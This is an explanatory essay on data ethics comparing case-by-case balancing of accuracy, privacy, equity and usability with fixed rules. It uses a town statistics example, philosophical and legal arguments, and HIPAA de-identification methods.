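# Balancing values or following rules in data ethics

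## What it means to balance values, or to follow rules, when working with data

Data ethics is the study of how people ought to collect, protect, analyse and publish information, especially about other people. Much of it concerns choices in which every option has a drawback. Suppose a statistical office must decide how much detail to publish about incomes in a town of 2,000 residents. A table by street, age and ethnic group would help the town council decide where to open a clinic. But some cells would cover only one or two people, and anyone who knows that a widow is the only person over eighty on Mill Street could read her income from the table. The office can merge the age groups into wider ones, leave the smallest cells blank, or change the figures slightly at random. Each of these protects the widow but gives the council a less detailed or less accurate table.

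Data workers approach such a choice in two ways. Some weigh the council's need against the widow's exposure and look for the best compromise. Others think that if the office promised her confidentiality, the clinic is irrelevant, because such a promise rules out some tables before any weighing starts. Both approaches depend on what accuracy, privacy, equity and usability mean, and all four are harder to define than they look.

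### Four values, each with several measures

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *A Framework for Data Quality* (2020) defines accuracy as the closeness of an estimate to the true value. Statisticians from across the US federal agencies wrote the framework as a common vocabulary. An estimate can be inaccurate because of bias, a tendency to err in one direction, or imprecision, a scatter around the right answer. The same error also matters more in a small count. Adding three people to a count of 1,500 raises it by 0.2%, while adding three to a count of six raises it by 50%, so a table can be accurate on average and useless for its smallest groups.

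Privacy has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, which the UK government adopts in its *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) for public servants, it means handling personal data with respect, only for its intended purposes and on a proper legal basis. In the narrow sense, it means confidentiality, the obligation not to disclose information to people with no authority to see it. An office could keep perfect confidentiality and still violate privacy in the broad sense by using the widow's answers for an internal purpose she never heard of. Statisticians mostly measure confidentiality. They may count the cells with very few people in them, or estimate the share of residents open to re-identification, which means that an outsider could work out which person a supposedly anonymous record or statistic describes. (The discussion of the 2020 US census covers differential privacy, a mathematical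 limit on what a publication can reveal about any one person.) Martens (2020), in *FAT Flow*, a data ethics framework for companies, calls privacy "not a boolean but continuous criterion" and thinks that detecting fraud justifies more use of private data than recommending music does. Someone who believes that a promise of confidentiality is either kept or broken will reject that description, and much of the disagreement between balancers and rule-followers is already present in the choice of whether to measure privacy by degree.

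Equity, which many codes call fairness, concerns how the benefits and harms of data fall on different groups. In the town, it might mean that every ethnic group's figures have the same relative error, that every group runs the same risk of re-identification, or just that every group appears in the table. These aims easily conflict. If the office blanks out a small minority's row, it protects those residents but also removes them from the evidence the council will act on.

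For systems that make predictions about people, the UK guidance offers two measures of fairness. Demographic parity holds when the same proportion of each group gets a given outcome, and equalised odds holds when the system is right and wrong at the same rates for each group. Such measures can conflict with one another and with other values. *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, a Communications of the ACM column based on interviews with data scientists, gives the example of a commercial score that predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The company answered that its score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different recorded rates, a score cannot in general be equally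 accurate for each and also have the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate for both. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

Usability is how well people can find, understand and act on the data. The Federal Committee calls this utility and divides it into relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality and granularity (the amount of detail). In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) surveyed people who use data at work and concluded that firms trying to improve their data focused on accuracy, while users cared about many other qualities too. An agency can sometimes serve two of these aims in turn. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, publishes an early estimate of gross domestic product to be timely, then revises it for accuracy as better data arrive.

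The town office has no such escape, because a disclosed income stays disclosed. It faces a trade-off, meaning that it can get more of one value only by accepting less of another. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that the risk of disclosure rises with detail, especially for small places and small groups, and that random changes that reduce the risk also make the data less accurate. Not all values conflict in this way. A better list of the town's addresses would probably improve both accuracy and equity, since the households missing from such lists are seldom a random selection.

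### Three possible tables

Suppose the office has three versions ready. Release A has 2% error and a 5% risk of re-identification, Release B has 5% error and 1% risk, and Release C has 6% error and 3% risk.

Nobody should choose C, because B has both less error and less risk. The frontier (or Pareto frontier) is the set of options that cannot be improved on one value without losing on another, and it includes A and B but not C. Moving from A to B adds 3 points of error and removes 4 points of risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on a weight, meaning how much of one value the office will give up for a unit of another.

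Let *w* be the number of points of error the office would accept to remove one point of risk, and let the penalty for a release be its error plus *w* times its risk. The penalty is 2 + 5*w* for A and 5 + *w* for B, so B has the lower penalty when *w* is greater than 0.75.

| Release | Error | Risk | Cost if *w* = 0.5 | Cost if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 4.5 | 7 |
| B | 5% | 1% | 5.5 | 6 |
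| C | 6% | 3% | 7.5 | 9 |

The arithmetic rules out C at every weight, but it doesn't determine *w*. Facts can inform the choice of *w*. For example, if fraudsters are known to search such tables for elderly people with money, *w* should go up. But two statisticians who agree on every such fact may still disagree about how bad exposure is compared with error, and no further measurement of the town will settle that disagreement.

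The single figure for risk also doesn't show who bears it. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 residents belong to an ethnic minority. If A's risk falls evenly, it exposes 100 residents, five of them from the minority. B exposes 20 residents, but all 20 might be from the minority, because people in small groups are the easiest to identify. B would then expose a fifth as many residents as A overall, but four times as many from the minority. An office that cares about equity would want to know this before debating *w*.

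### Balancing, fixed rules and priority orderings

Balancing means deciding by weighing how well each option serves several values, none of which always takes priority. The formula with *w* is one rather rigid way to do this. A panel that argues about A and B and then votes is also balancing, though none of its members could state a weight.

A fixed rule requires or bans something whatever the other consequences in a particular case. "Publish no table with a re-identification risk above 4%" is a fixed rule. It rules out A, and the office can then choose B as the more accurate of the two remaining tables, without anyone mentioning *w*. Somebody still had to choose 4%, and a limit of 6% would have let A through. Under a rule, people make the judgement earlier, and perhaps different people make it. This may be why the office wants a rule, because the official who sets the limit does not yet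 know whose clinic it will affect.

A fixed rule can select a release that no weight would select. A Release D with 4% error and 4% risk would lie on the frontier, since neither A nor B beats it on both counts. But no value of *w* selects it, because its weighted sum of error and risk, 4 + 4*w*, is lower than A's only if *w* is above 2 and lower than B's only if *w* is below one third. An office that capped error and risk at 4.5% each would choose D and reject the other three.

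A priority ordering ranks values so that a lower one counts only once the higher one is satisfied. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. The result depends on what counts as satisfying the higher value. If privacy comes first and the office must make the risk as low as possible, it can't publish any table, and accuracy is never considered. If privacy counts as satisfied at a stated level, say a risk of 4%, the ordering works much like the fixed rule above, except that it also specifies what to consider next.

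### Philosophers on weighing and on limits

The best-known account of duties that can be outweighed comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he called them prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle what I ought to do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. When several apply, I have to study the situation until I reach a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which is the most pressing. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and come across the victims of an accident, I should stop and help. But the promise still counts, and if breaking it would do only as much good as keeping it, I should keep it. Ross thought two other theories were too simple. Immanuel Kant had held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, have no exceptions, and utilitarians such as G. E. Moore recognised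 only the duty to produce the most good.

Ross thought the duty not to harm people starts out stricter than the duty to benefit them. On his view, only a substantial benefit can justify harming someone on purpose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *William David Ross*, 2010). For the town, this suggests that a slightly better site for the clinic would not justify exposing the widow, even if it did marginally more good than harm overall.

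Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, took the plurality of values further. He held that liberty, equality, mercy, justice and truth are all genuine values, and that they can conflict even when no one has misunderstood them (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*). He also thought there was no common scale for comparing the importance of any two values in the abstract. He therefore rejected any general ranking of values, and would presumably have been just as suspicious of a *w* fixed once for every town.

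In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what may be done in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals to be weighed against others. The difference matters when violating a right would prevent more violations of the same right. Lecture notes from Pomona College give the example of a sheriff who could stop a riot, and save ten innocent people, by executing one innocent person. A sheriff whose aim is to minimise the deaths of innocents should carry out the execution, but may not do so if the right not to be killed is a side constraint. Similarly, if confidentiality is a side constraint, an office may not leak one resident's record even to prevent ten leaks at other agencies.

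Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. Someone who puts up with the dentist's drill is later spared a worse toothache, so the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. The widow who loses her privacy gains nothing when another family lives nearer to a clinic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes him as saying that "no moral balancing act can take place among us".

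One can accept much of this without treating constraints as absolute. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, criticizes Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing in the 1970s and 1980s, described rights as trumps. For Dworkin, a right defeats the ordinary argument that the community as a whole would be somewhat better off without it, but a government may still override it to protect the rights of others or to prevent a catastrophe. Such a right works as a rule in most cases, but in an emergency it is weighed against other considerations and given very heavy weight.

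### Why balancing is not "anything goes"

Balancing can be abused to justify whatever the person doing it already wanted, as people who distrust it often suspect (objections to the image of the scale are covered with the arguments for each approach), but the method does not make every answer equally good. Whatever its values, an office makes an error if it publishes Release C, works from a wrong estimate of the risk, overlooks the minority, or sets *w* at 0.5 for a poor district and at 1 for a rich one without a reason for the difference.

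Berlin faced the same suspicion when he was accused of relativism. He answered that if I like my coffee white and you like yours black, we have nothing to discuss. He thought conflicts between values are different because each side can see the force of what the other is defending, and because no decent balance could include some things, such as slavery. Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano, however, both thought Berlin's pluralism was indistinguishable from relativism.

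Medical ethics offers a more practical answer. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress organise the subject around respect for autonomy, not harming, doing good, and justice. They take from Ross the idea that any of these principles can give way to another, but they set conditions. Anyone who infringes one principle to follow another must have good reasons for that preference, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative, and must infringe the principle as little as the aim allows. In the town's case, the last two conditions would require the office to ask whether the council could site its clinic just as well using wider age bands. If it could, choosing the detailed table would be wrong, even though the clinic matters a great deal.

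### Codes that mix the two

Professional codes usually combine balancing with rules. The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022), for example, contain nearly every form of reasoning described above. In the preamble, the Association accepts that its principles "may require balancing competing interests". According to Amstat News (2023), the Association's magazine, the 2022 revision clarified this point and added that practitioners with an unexpected problem should look to the guidelines for guidance, not for exceptions.

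Later in the guidelines, a statistician must not use statistics to mislead any stakeholder, "regardless of personal or institutional interests or external pressures". This is a fixed rule that works like a side constraint. When interests conflict, scientific integrity and the guidelines themselves take precedence, which is a loose priority ordering. Statisticians must obey laws and regulations unless there is "a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise", so under Ross's method other duties could outweigh even this one. Under the clause closest to the town's problem, statisticians should minimise the risk of re-identification when they share data and explain how removing identities has affected accuracy. The clause gives no figure for how much accuracy they should be willing to lose.

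The UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* similarly warns that collecting more demographic information may help a team find bias but reduce people's privacy. It recommends consulting the affected communities, checking legal and human rights frameworks, and weighing proportionality and necessity. A data scientist interviewed for the *Communications of the ACM* column faced this problem when deciding whether to "know" the gender of the people in a model. The scientist could use that information to test for gender bias, or leave it out and truthfully claim that gender had played no part. Under the framework, a British official in that position can weigh these two options, but must comply with the Equality Act and must complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

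In *Data Policy as Translational Ethics*, the philosopher and data scientist David Danks lists as one shortcoming of lists of principles that they offer "no decision procedure for conflicts". This criticism is fair for the parts of these codes that call for balancing, but much less so for the flat prohibitions. A statistician whose employer wants a misleading chart does not need a procedure for weighing the employer's interests, because the Association's rule already excludes them.

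## The arguments for balancing and the arguments for fixed rules

The ban on misleading charts settles the statistician's problem because an employer's wish to mislead deserves no weight. Data workers more often face two competing demands that both deserve weight and that their code requires them to meet. Supporters of balancing start from these cases.

### When principles conflict

The main argument for balancing is that people who work with data must weigh principles against each other in each case, because they accept several principles at once, these principles sometimes conflict, and the lists that contain them don't rank them.

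Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, give the example of the Royal Free Hospital in London, which worked with the AI company Google DeepMind to diagnose acute kidney injury earlier. The project used patients' records, so improving care conflicted with protecting privacy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles, and that there was no universally accepted hierarchy for settling conflicts between principles. Words like "fairness" also mean different things to people with different politics, so people can agree on a list of principles while disagreeing about what it means, and developers later have to settle that disagreement on their own. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a review of philosophical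 work on AI agents, say that software engineers still have this problem.

One reply is that the lists have more structure than they appear to. Canca (2020) separates core principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and justice) from instrumental ones such as consent, privacy and transparency, which matter because they protect the core values. Suppose a research team must choose between telling patients exactly where it stores their records and hiding the location from thieves. On this view, the team can ask which choice better protects the patients' autonomy instead of comparing transparency with privacy. That would settle some conflicts, but not one between respecting a patient's autonomy and protecting their health, since both are core. It also won't persuade anyone who values privacy for its own sake.

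A more serious problem is that the conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that somebody has to rank or weigh the principles at some point. A legislature or professional body could do that once and write the result down as a rule. The balancer needs a further argument to show that people should weigh the principles case by case.

### Cases the rule-makers did not foresee

One argument for balancing is that people who write rules cannot anticipate every case, but the rules still apply to the cases they missed. When following a rule would defeat its purpose, people do better to go back to the reasons behind the rule and weigh those.

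In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some medical algorithms diagnose more accurately than doctors but cannot give such an explanation, and that everyone affected might reasonably prefer the better diagnosis. Rules about data collection can also work against their purpose. US credit law generally stops lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgages. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022), Datta, Nissani and colleagues argue that keeping such information out of the data helps discrimination to continue. A lender with no record of race will find it hard to check whether its scoring system treats applicants differently by race.

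Defenders of rules can answer that people need to know in advance what others will do with their data. If the town's statistical office may reconsider confidentiality for a good enough clinic, it has promised the widow only that it will do what seems best at the time. She has to decide whether to answer the survey before she knows what the office will do. Even Whittlestone and colleagues, who favour working through conflicts case by case, grant that a narrow commitment, such as refusing to develop technology for autonomous weapons, guides action and lets outsiders hold people to account.

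The argument from unforeseen cases is strong where technology changes quickly and the rule exists to produce good results. It is much weaker where the rule is a promise, because people can't rely on a promise if whoever made it reconsiders it in every hard case.

### Trade-offs that nobody notices

Balancers also point out that refusing to weigh values does not prevent a trade-off, because any table or program serves some values better than others, whether or not anyone intended it. They conclude that people should examine the trade-off before making it.

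Cheong and colleagues use the example of coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with some independence. An agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal details go into the logs, and whether a blind user's screen reader can read the new page. A developer approves the change, but "nobody may have made these choices deliberately". Human teams also make such choices without deliberation. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) warn in *Implementing Responsible AI* that developers may settle a conflict between principles haphazardly, letting one win outright without properly comparing the risks and benefits.

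There are two good replies. The first is that vagueness can be useful. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, an article on trade-offs in machine learning, defends "constructive ambiguity". If a committee leaves the phrase "good applicant" undefined, members who would never agree on a formula can still work together, and the committee can leave room for discretion later. The second is that a person can recognize a loss without treating it as a reason to break a rule. A statistician who keeps her promise of confidentiality to the widow knows that the council will have worse figures, but she does not think this loss, however carefully measured, entitles her to break her word.

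The remaining argument is for finding out what would be lost under each option, and people who favor fixed rules can accept it too. For example, an office that bans table cells with small counts ought to know which residents the ban removes from its tables.

### What a justified balance requires

Balancers have also tried to say when a balance is a good one. The best-known conditions are Beauchamp and Childress's, four of which have already come up. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, set out all six for people who build AI systems. The same paper contains an example from banking to which the conditions apply well. A bank identifies its customers by voice. Adding images of their faces would raise accuracy by 10%, but the bank would then hold more personal information. To justify the change, the bank would have to show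 that:

1. it has stronger reasons to favour accuracy over privacy here than the other way round;
2. the images have a realistic chance of keeping impostors out of accounts;
3. no morally preferable alternative exists, such as giving customers a physical security key;
4. it infringes privacy no more than the purpose requires, for instance by discarding each photograph once it has extracted the measurements it needs;
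5. it minimises the remaining harm, for instance by encrypting those measurements and deleting them when a customer leaves;
6. it treats the people affected impartially, which would be doubtful if the system often failed to recognise women with darker skin, a known weakness of face recognition.

Outsiders can check much of this. An engineer can test whether the images stop impostors, and a customer can ask why a security key wouldn't do. The first condition is the hardest to check, and most of the moral disagreement is about how to meet it. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves developers to their own judgement. One team might try to maximise the total benefit while another gives priority to the worst-off customers, and their different systems could both satisfy all six conditions. The conditions therefore work well for identifying a careless balance, but are little help to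 someone choosing between two careful ones.

The principles also come from medicine, which has better means of enforcing them. Mittelstadt points out that doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have legal duties to the patient, a long record of past failures to learn from, and boards that can punish misconduct. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Most data scientists also don't need a licence to practise, so they can't lose one for balancing principles badly, as a doctor could.

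### Values with no common scale

Several objections deny that weighing makes sense at all. The best known is the argument from incommensurability, the lack of a common measure:

1. To balance two values, a person must compare them on a single scale.
2. Accuracy and privacy have no single scale.
3. Therefore nobody can balance them.

Sanchez (2011), in *The Trouble With "Balance" Metaphors*, notes that a real scale can compare toasters with giraffes because it measures only their weight. People who talk of balancing privacy and security rarely say what takes the place of weight. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that balancing such interests was like "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The town office's *w*, which converts points of risk into points of error, doesn't remove this objection, because somebody must first assume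 the conversion rate that Scalia thought did not exist.

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects the first premise. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argued that two things can be comparable, or "on a par", even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose a statistician thinks neither a detailed table nor a coarser, safer one is better. If they were exactly equal, correcting one small error in the detailed table should make it the better of the two, but she may well find that it doesn't. She can still compare them, because she would easily judge the detailed table worse if it were full of errors. Other philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, took it as a sign that the options cannot be compared when a small improvement doesn't make one better. But Raz's reading doesn't fit easily with how readily people rank the extreme cases.

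Partial rankings, which the economist Amartya Sen did much to develop, offer a more practical reply, because a panel needs a precise weight only when its choice depends on it. Members who cannot agree on *w* may still agree that it lies between 1 and 3. That is enough to choose Release B, because it has the lowest penalty of the four tables at every weight in that range. If they can agree only that *w* is between 0.5 and 1, they cannot rank A against B, but they can still discard C and D.

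Incommensurability also only partly supports fixed rules. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished a strong kind, in which neither value outweighs the other and the two are not equal, from a weak kind, in which one value simply takes priority. The weak kind supports a priority ordering, but the strong kind is as much a problem for a rule that caps risk at 4% as for a weight, because whoever chose 4% rather than 6% had to compare the extra safety with the lost detail.

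### Picturing the conflict wrongly

On a pair of scales, one side rises only when the other falls. People who picture privacy and security this way tend to assume that every loss of privacy brings some security, which encourages them to accept losses that bring none. Sanchez suspects that this explains part of the appeal of "security theater", measures that intrude on people without making them safer. The lawyer Mireille Hildebrandt (2013) similarly argues in *Balance or Trade-off?* that people often use the image of a balance to defend a trade-off, and concludes that any measure that infringes a right must come with effective safeguards.

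This complaint about the metaphor is fair, but careful balancing does not depend on the metaphor. One reader answered Sanchez that a balancer can reject an intrusive measure because there is nothing to weigh against the intrusion. Another suggested replacing the scale with a graph that has privacy on one axis, security on the other, and a border marking the best available combinations. That border is the frontier, and an office that checks whether a release lies on it would never publish Release C.

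The trade-offs between values can also change. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another, from conflicts that arise only because current technology or institutions are inadequate. When a conflict is of the second kind, an organisation can sometimes wait and fund research into a method that serves both values. Waiting also does harm, since it delays diagnosis for patients who could have had one earlier.

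### Conflicts created by the measurements

Fazelpour argues that two measures may conflict even when the values they stand for do not. Machine-learning researchers often find that making a model fairer, by some numerical definition, makes it less accurate, and many conclude that society must choose between accuracy and fairness.

The mathematics behind the finding is simple. Take every model that a team could build, and then only those that meet its fairness requirement. The fair models are a subset of all the models, so

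lowest error among fair models ≥ lowest error among all models.

The most accurate fair model can be as accurate as the most accurate model overall. Many models usually come close to the lowest error, and some of them may be fair. Suppose the most accurate model is wrong 10% of the time and the team regards anything up to 11% as accurate enough. A trade-off exists only if no fair model has an error of 11% or less. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu report from the literature that fairness requirements never improve accuracy. This must be true when the measure of accuracy and the set of models are fixed, because the fair models are part of that set.

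Fazelpour objects that the measure may be wrong, and he describes three ways a loss on that measure can be a gain in practice. First, a health system may want to find the patients with the greatest needs but train its model to predict spending. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict it accurately and still overlook sick people. A better target could make the system both fairer and more accurate about what doctors care about. Second, most such models advise a human expert. A slightly less accurate model that a doctor understands may lead to better joint decisions than a more accurate one that the doctor ignores or misreads. Third, effects change over time. An updated model may make fewer errors overall but new ones in the cases where its users had learned to trust it.

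If a bank evens out its approval rates by lending to people who cannot repay, their defaults may damage their credit records and, over time, widen the gap the bank wanted to close.

Datta and colleagues make a similar complaint about privacy. Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about one person, but it doesn't address whether anyone should have collected the data or what they may use it for. Even a perfect score on this mathematical measure would not reassure the 64% of US adults who, in a survey the paper cites, were uncomfortable with companies sharing their data with outside researchers trying to improve society.

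Fazelpour accepts that better measurement won't remove every conflict. For example, consulting more people can improve a model's design, but it also causes delay. In published statistics, greater accuracy often unavoidably reduces privacy. If a cell covers only the widow, an exact figure for that cell is her income, and no better definition of accuracy or privacy will change that. The objection gives people a good reason to examine their measures before weighing values against each other, though they may still have to weigh them afterwards.

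### One person's loss and another person's gain

Even when a conflict is real and the measures are sound, weighing two values doesn't show whose interests are on each side. Waldron raised this problem in *Security and Liberty* (2003), after governments had responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by calling for a new balance between the two. A person can sensibly give up some liberty for greater safety. But when most citizens gain safety and a few, mainly from minorities, lose liberty, nobody is trading their own liberty for their own safety. Adding up the gains and losses as if they belonged to one person hides this, an objection Nozick also made.

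Differential privacy protects everyone by adding noise to published counts, but Datta and colleagues point out that the resulting errors are most serious for small minority communities, whose public funding can depend on those counts.

Balancers reply that almost every public decision, such as building roads or taking a census, imposes costs on some people for the benefit of others, so a rule against doing this would forbid most of what governments do. They can also weigh how costs and benefits are distributed, by recording each group's losses separately or by counting harm to the worst-off more heavily. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because the people who lose still have no veto. A big enough benefit to everyone else will outweigh even a heavily weighted harm.

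### Whether rights survive weighing

The constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis thinks that this is what makes balancing dangerous. His target is proportionality, a test that courts in many countries apply when a government restricts a right. The government must have a legitimate goal, the restriction must help to achieve it, no less intrusive measure may work equally well, and the burden on the person must not be excessive. The argument of Tsakyrakis, in *Total Freedom*, is roughly as follows:

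1. A right protects a person's dignity even against the welfare of society as a whole.
2. Proportionality treats rights as interests and asks how much of each interest to give up.
3. So a court that relies on proportionality stops protecting rights as rights.

He complains that under this approach nearly any wish counts as a right. German courts have treated feeding pigeons in public squares as a matter of constitutional rights, which gives it the same status as freedom from torture until the weighing starts. The weighing then depends on a common measure, and he thinks nobody has explained what it is.

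Kai Möller, a legal scholar who defends the proportionality test, distinguishes two meanings of "balancing" in *Proportionality* (2012). "Interest balancing" means measuring the interests and comparing the amounts. "Balancing as reasoning" means making a moral argument about which interest should prevail, which need not involve measuring. For example, everyone agrees that it would be disproportionate for a state to kill one randomly chosen person for his organs, even to save five patients. Lives are at stake on both sides, so there is a common scale, and five is more than one. The killing is still disproportionate because a state cannot demand that sacrifice of anyone.

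Möller also argues that critics blame the test for the mistakes of particular judges. In a case about a film that many Austrian Catholics considered blasphemous, the European Court of Human Rights weighed free expression against the feelings of believers, who could have stayed away from the cinema. Tsakyrakis would give those feelings no weight. Möller answers that a court can do this within the test by first ruling that protecting people from such offence is not a legitimate goal.

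This reply succeeds, but it makes "balancing" too broad to separate the two approaches. If an argument that concludes "never do this" still counts as balancing, then so does a sheriff's refusal to execute an innocent man. In the narrower sense, in which no value always wins, the ban on killing for organs is a side constraint. The legal scholar Francisco Urbina, who went on to write *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017), objected that such an open test leaves judges to reason without help from the law. Möller's 2014 rejoinder holds that balancing privacy against security just means developing a moral argument about how much of each to protect. That may suit a judge who has months to decide and must publish reasons, but a data analyst with a deadline who hears "balance privacy and accuracy" is more likely to treat it as a calculation.

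### Who does the weighing

Analysts who balance values choose the weights, and they or their employers often have a stake in the result. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a weight was chosen sincerely or because it was convenient, so discretion will tend to favour those who hold it. Mittelstadt describes developers under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits. Sanderson and colleagues observe that teams sometimes rank values by how difficult or expensive each would be to build into the system. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon find in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* that public bodies, experts and private companies prioritise different principles.

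But companies can also influence the people who write rules. A company that persuades a regulator to set a limit at 6% instead of 4% benefits in every later case without having to win the argument again. The advantage of a rule is that people can usually read it and criticise it before they know whom it will hurt. A rule loses this advantage if it is secret, or so vague that the company decides what it means.

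The computer scientist and social scientist Ben Green raises a different problem, which would remain even if every data scientist were honest and disinterested. Choices between values decide who gets what. In a democracy such choices are political, and technical skill gives nobody the authority to make them for everyone else. *Are Ethics Enough in Data Science?*, a teaching text adapted partly from Green's essay *Data Science as Political Action*, gives an example from the 1920s, when many American cities called in traffic engineers. The engineers retimed the signals to let cars flow freely. They regarded this as a neutral improvement in efficiency, but it helped turn streets where people had walked into roads for motorists. The text warns against leaving such decisions to "unelected and unaccountable technical experts". It also argues that data scientists can't avoid responsibility by claiming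 neutrality, since accepting the existing arrangement is taking a side too.

Green's objection applies equally to balancing and to fixed rules. Statisticians make a political choice whether they privately settle on a 4% limit or on *w*. The objection gives them a reason to take the question to the public or its representatives. But those representatives cannot review every rounded figure, and they may have their own interest in what the figures show. A sensible division would leave the main purposes and limits to a public body and the detailed choices to experts who have to explain them.

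### Balancing within fixed limits

That division leads to a mixed view, which many codes and courts already follow in some form. The decision-maker first discards every option that breaks a fixed limit, then chooses among the rest by balancing values. Medicine works somewhat like this. According to Mittelstadt, clinicians seldom reason directly from high-level principles, relying more on precedents and specific norms within the bounds set by their institutions' policies.

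A limit can reverse the result even if the weights stay the same. At *w* = 1, the town office prefers Release B, which exposes 20 residents, to Release A, which exposes 100. But if all 20 belong to the ethnic minority, that group's risk of re-identification is 20% under B, compared with 5% under A. Suppose the office adds a rule that no group may face a risk above 10%. This excludes B, and A has the lowest penalty of the remaining tables. Choosing A exposes 15 fewer members of the minority, but also exposes 95 other residents who would have been safe under B. Someone who cares only about the total will think this a bad exchange, while someone persuaded by Waldron will think it unfair to protect the majority by concentrating the danger on a few.

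The difficulty with the mixed view is explaining where the limits come from. If the office set the 10% limit by weighing, a balancer can fairly ask why it should not weigh again when a very useful table has a risk of 10.1%. If the limit protects a right, a rule-follower can ask why the office allows any risk at all. The best answer is probably that there are different kinds of limits. The office should not relax a ban on handing over a named person's answers for the sake of a useful project, because the ban rests on a promise. The 10% limit is a convenient cutoff, which the office should change if it learns that re-identification has become easier. The office should record which kind each limit is, or it will eventually bargain over a promise or defend an arbitrary number as a matter of principle.

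Sometimes the limits exclude every table the office has prepared. The office can then publish nothing, or it can design another table, perhaps with wider age bands for the smallest groups, and check whether the council can still use it to choose a site for its clinic.

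## Removing identities from US health records: a fixed list and an expert's judgement

A US hospital that wants to share patients' records without asking each patient must first remove their identities. It can either remove a fixed list of details or have an expert judge the risk that patients could be identified. Both methods have the same legal result, which allows an unusually direct comparison of a rule with a judgement.

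The two routes come from the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule restricts what most health-care providers and insurers may do with records that identify a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. Once a hospital has "de-identified" its records by either route, the restrictions end and the hospital may share those records with anyone. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, accepts that some risk of re-identification remains.

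### The list of eighteen identifiers

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. It may keep the patient's state but no smaller area, except for the first three digits of the ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Otherwise it must replace those digits with 000. It must shorten dates, such as those of birth and admission, to the year, and put everyone over 89 into a single group, "90 or older". The last of the 18 kinds is a catch-all, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

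HHS settled on the fixed list in 2000 by balancing competing values, as McGraw (2013) describes in *Building public trust in uses of Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*. Some commenters had warned that nobody can truly de-identify a record about a person. HHS replied that the law called for a "reasonable balance" between risk and usefulness, and that demanding zero risk would prevent valuable research. It wanted a method that a clinic without a statistician could follow. It also made sure the list covered full birth dates and ZIP codes, because the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had used them to find the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts.

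An earlier, stricter draft ruled out Safe Harbor if the hospital had reason to know that the recipient could identify patients. Hospitals and insurers did not want to be liable for guessing wrongly what a recipient might look up, so HHS changed the test to actual knowledge.

### One record by both routes

Suppose the widow on Mill Street is 91, lives in a small New Hampshire town, and used to run the state university. She breaks her hip, and the hospital wants to share her record with researchers studying whether icy weather causes falls.

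| Field | Original | Safe Harbor | One possible expert version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Cole | Removed | Removed |
| Sex | Female | Female | Female |
| Birth or age | 12 May 1931 | 90 or older | 85 or older |
| Home | ZIP code 03601 | New Hampshire, 000 | Western New Hampshire |
| Admission | 3 February 2023 | 2023 | February 2023 |
| Former job | President of the state university | Removed | Removed |
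| Diagnosis | Broken hip | Broken hip | Broken hip |

A clerk with a checklist could make most of the Safe Harbor changes. The ZIP code digits 036 become 000 because that area was one of 17 with 20,000 people or fewer in the 2000 census, though the hospital should check newer figures. The patient's occupation takes more thought because occupation is not on the list. In an almost identical example, HHS concludes that the hospital must remove the occupation because it would clearly identify the patient.

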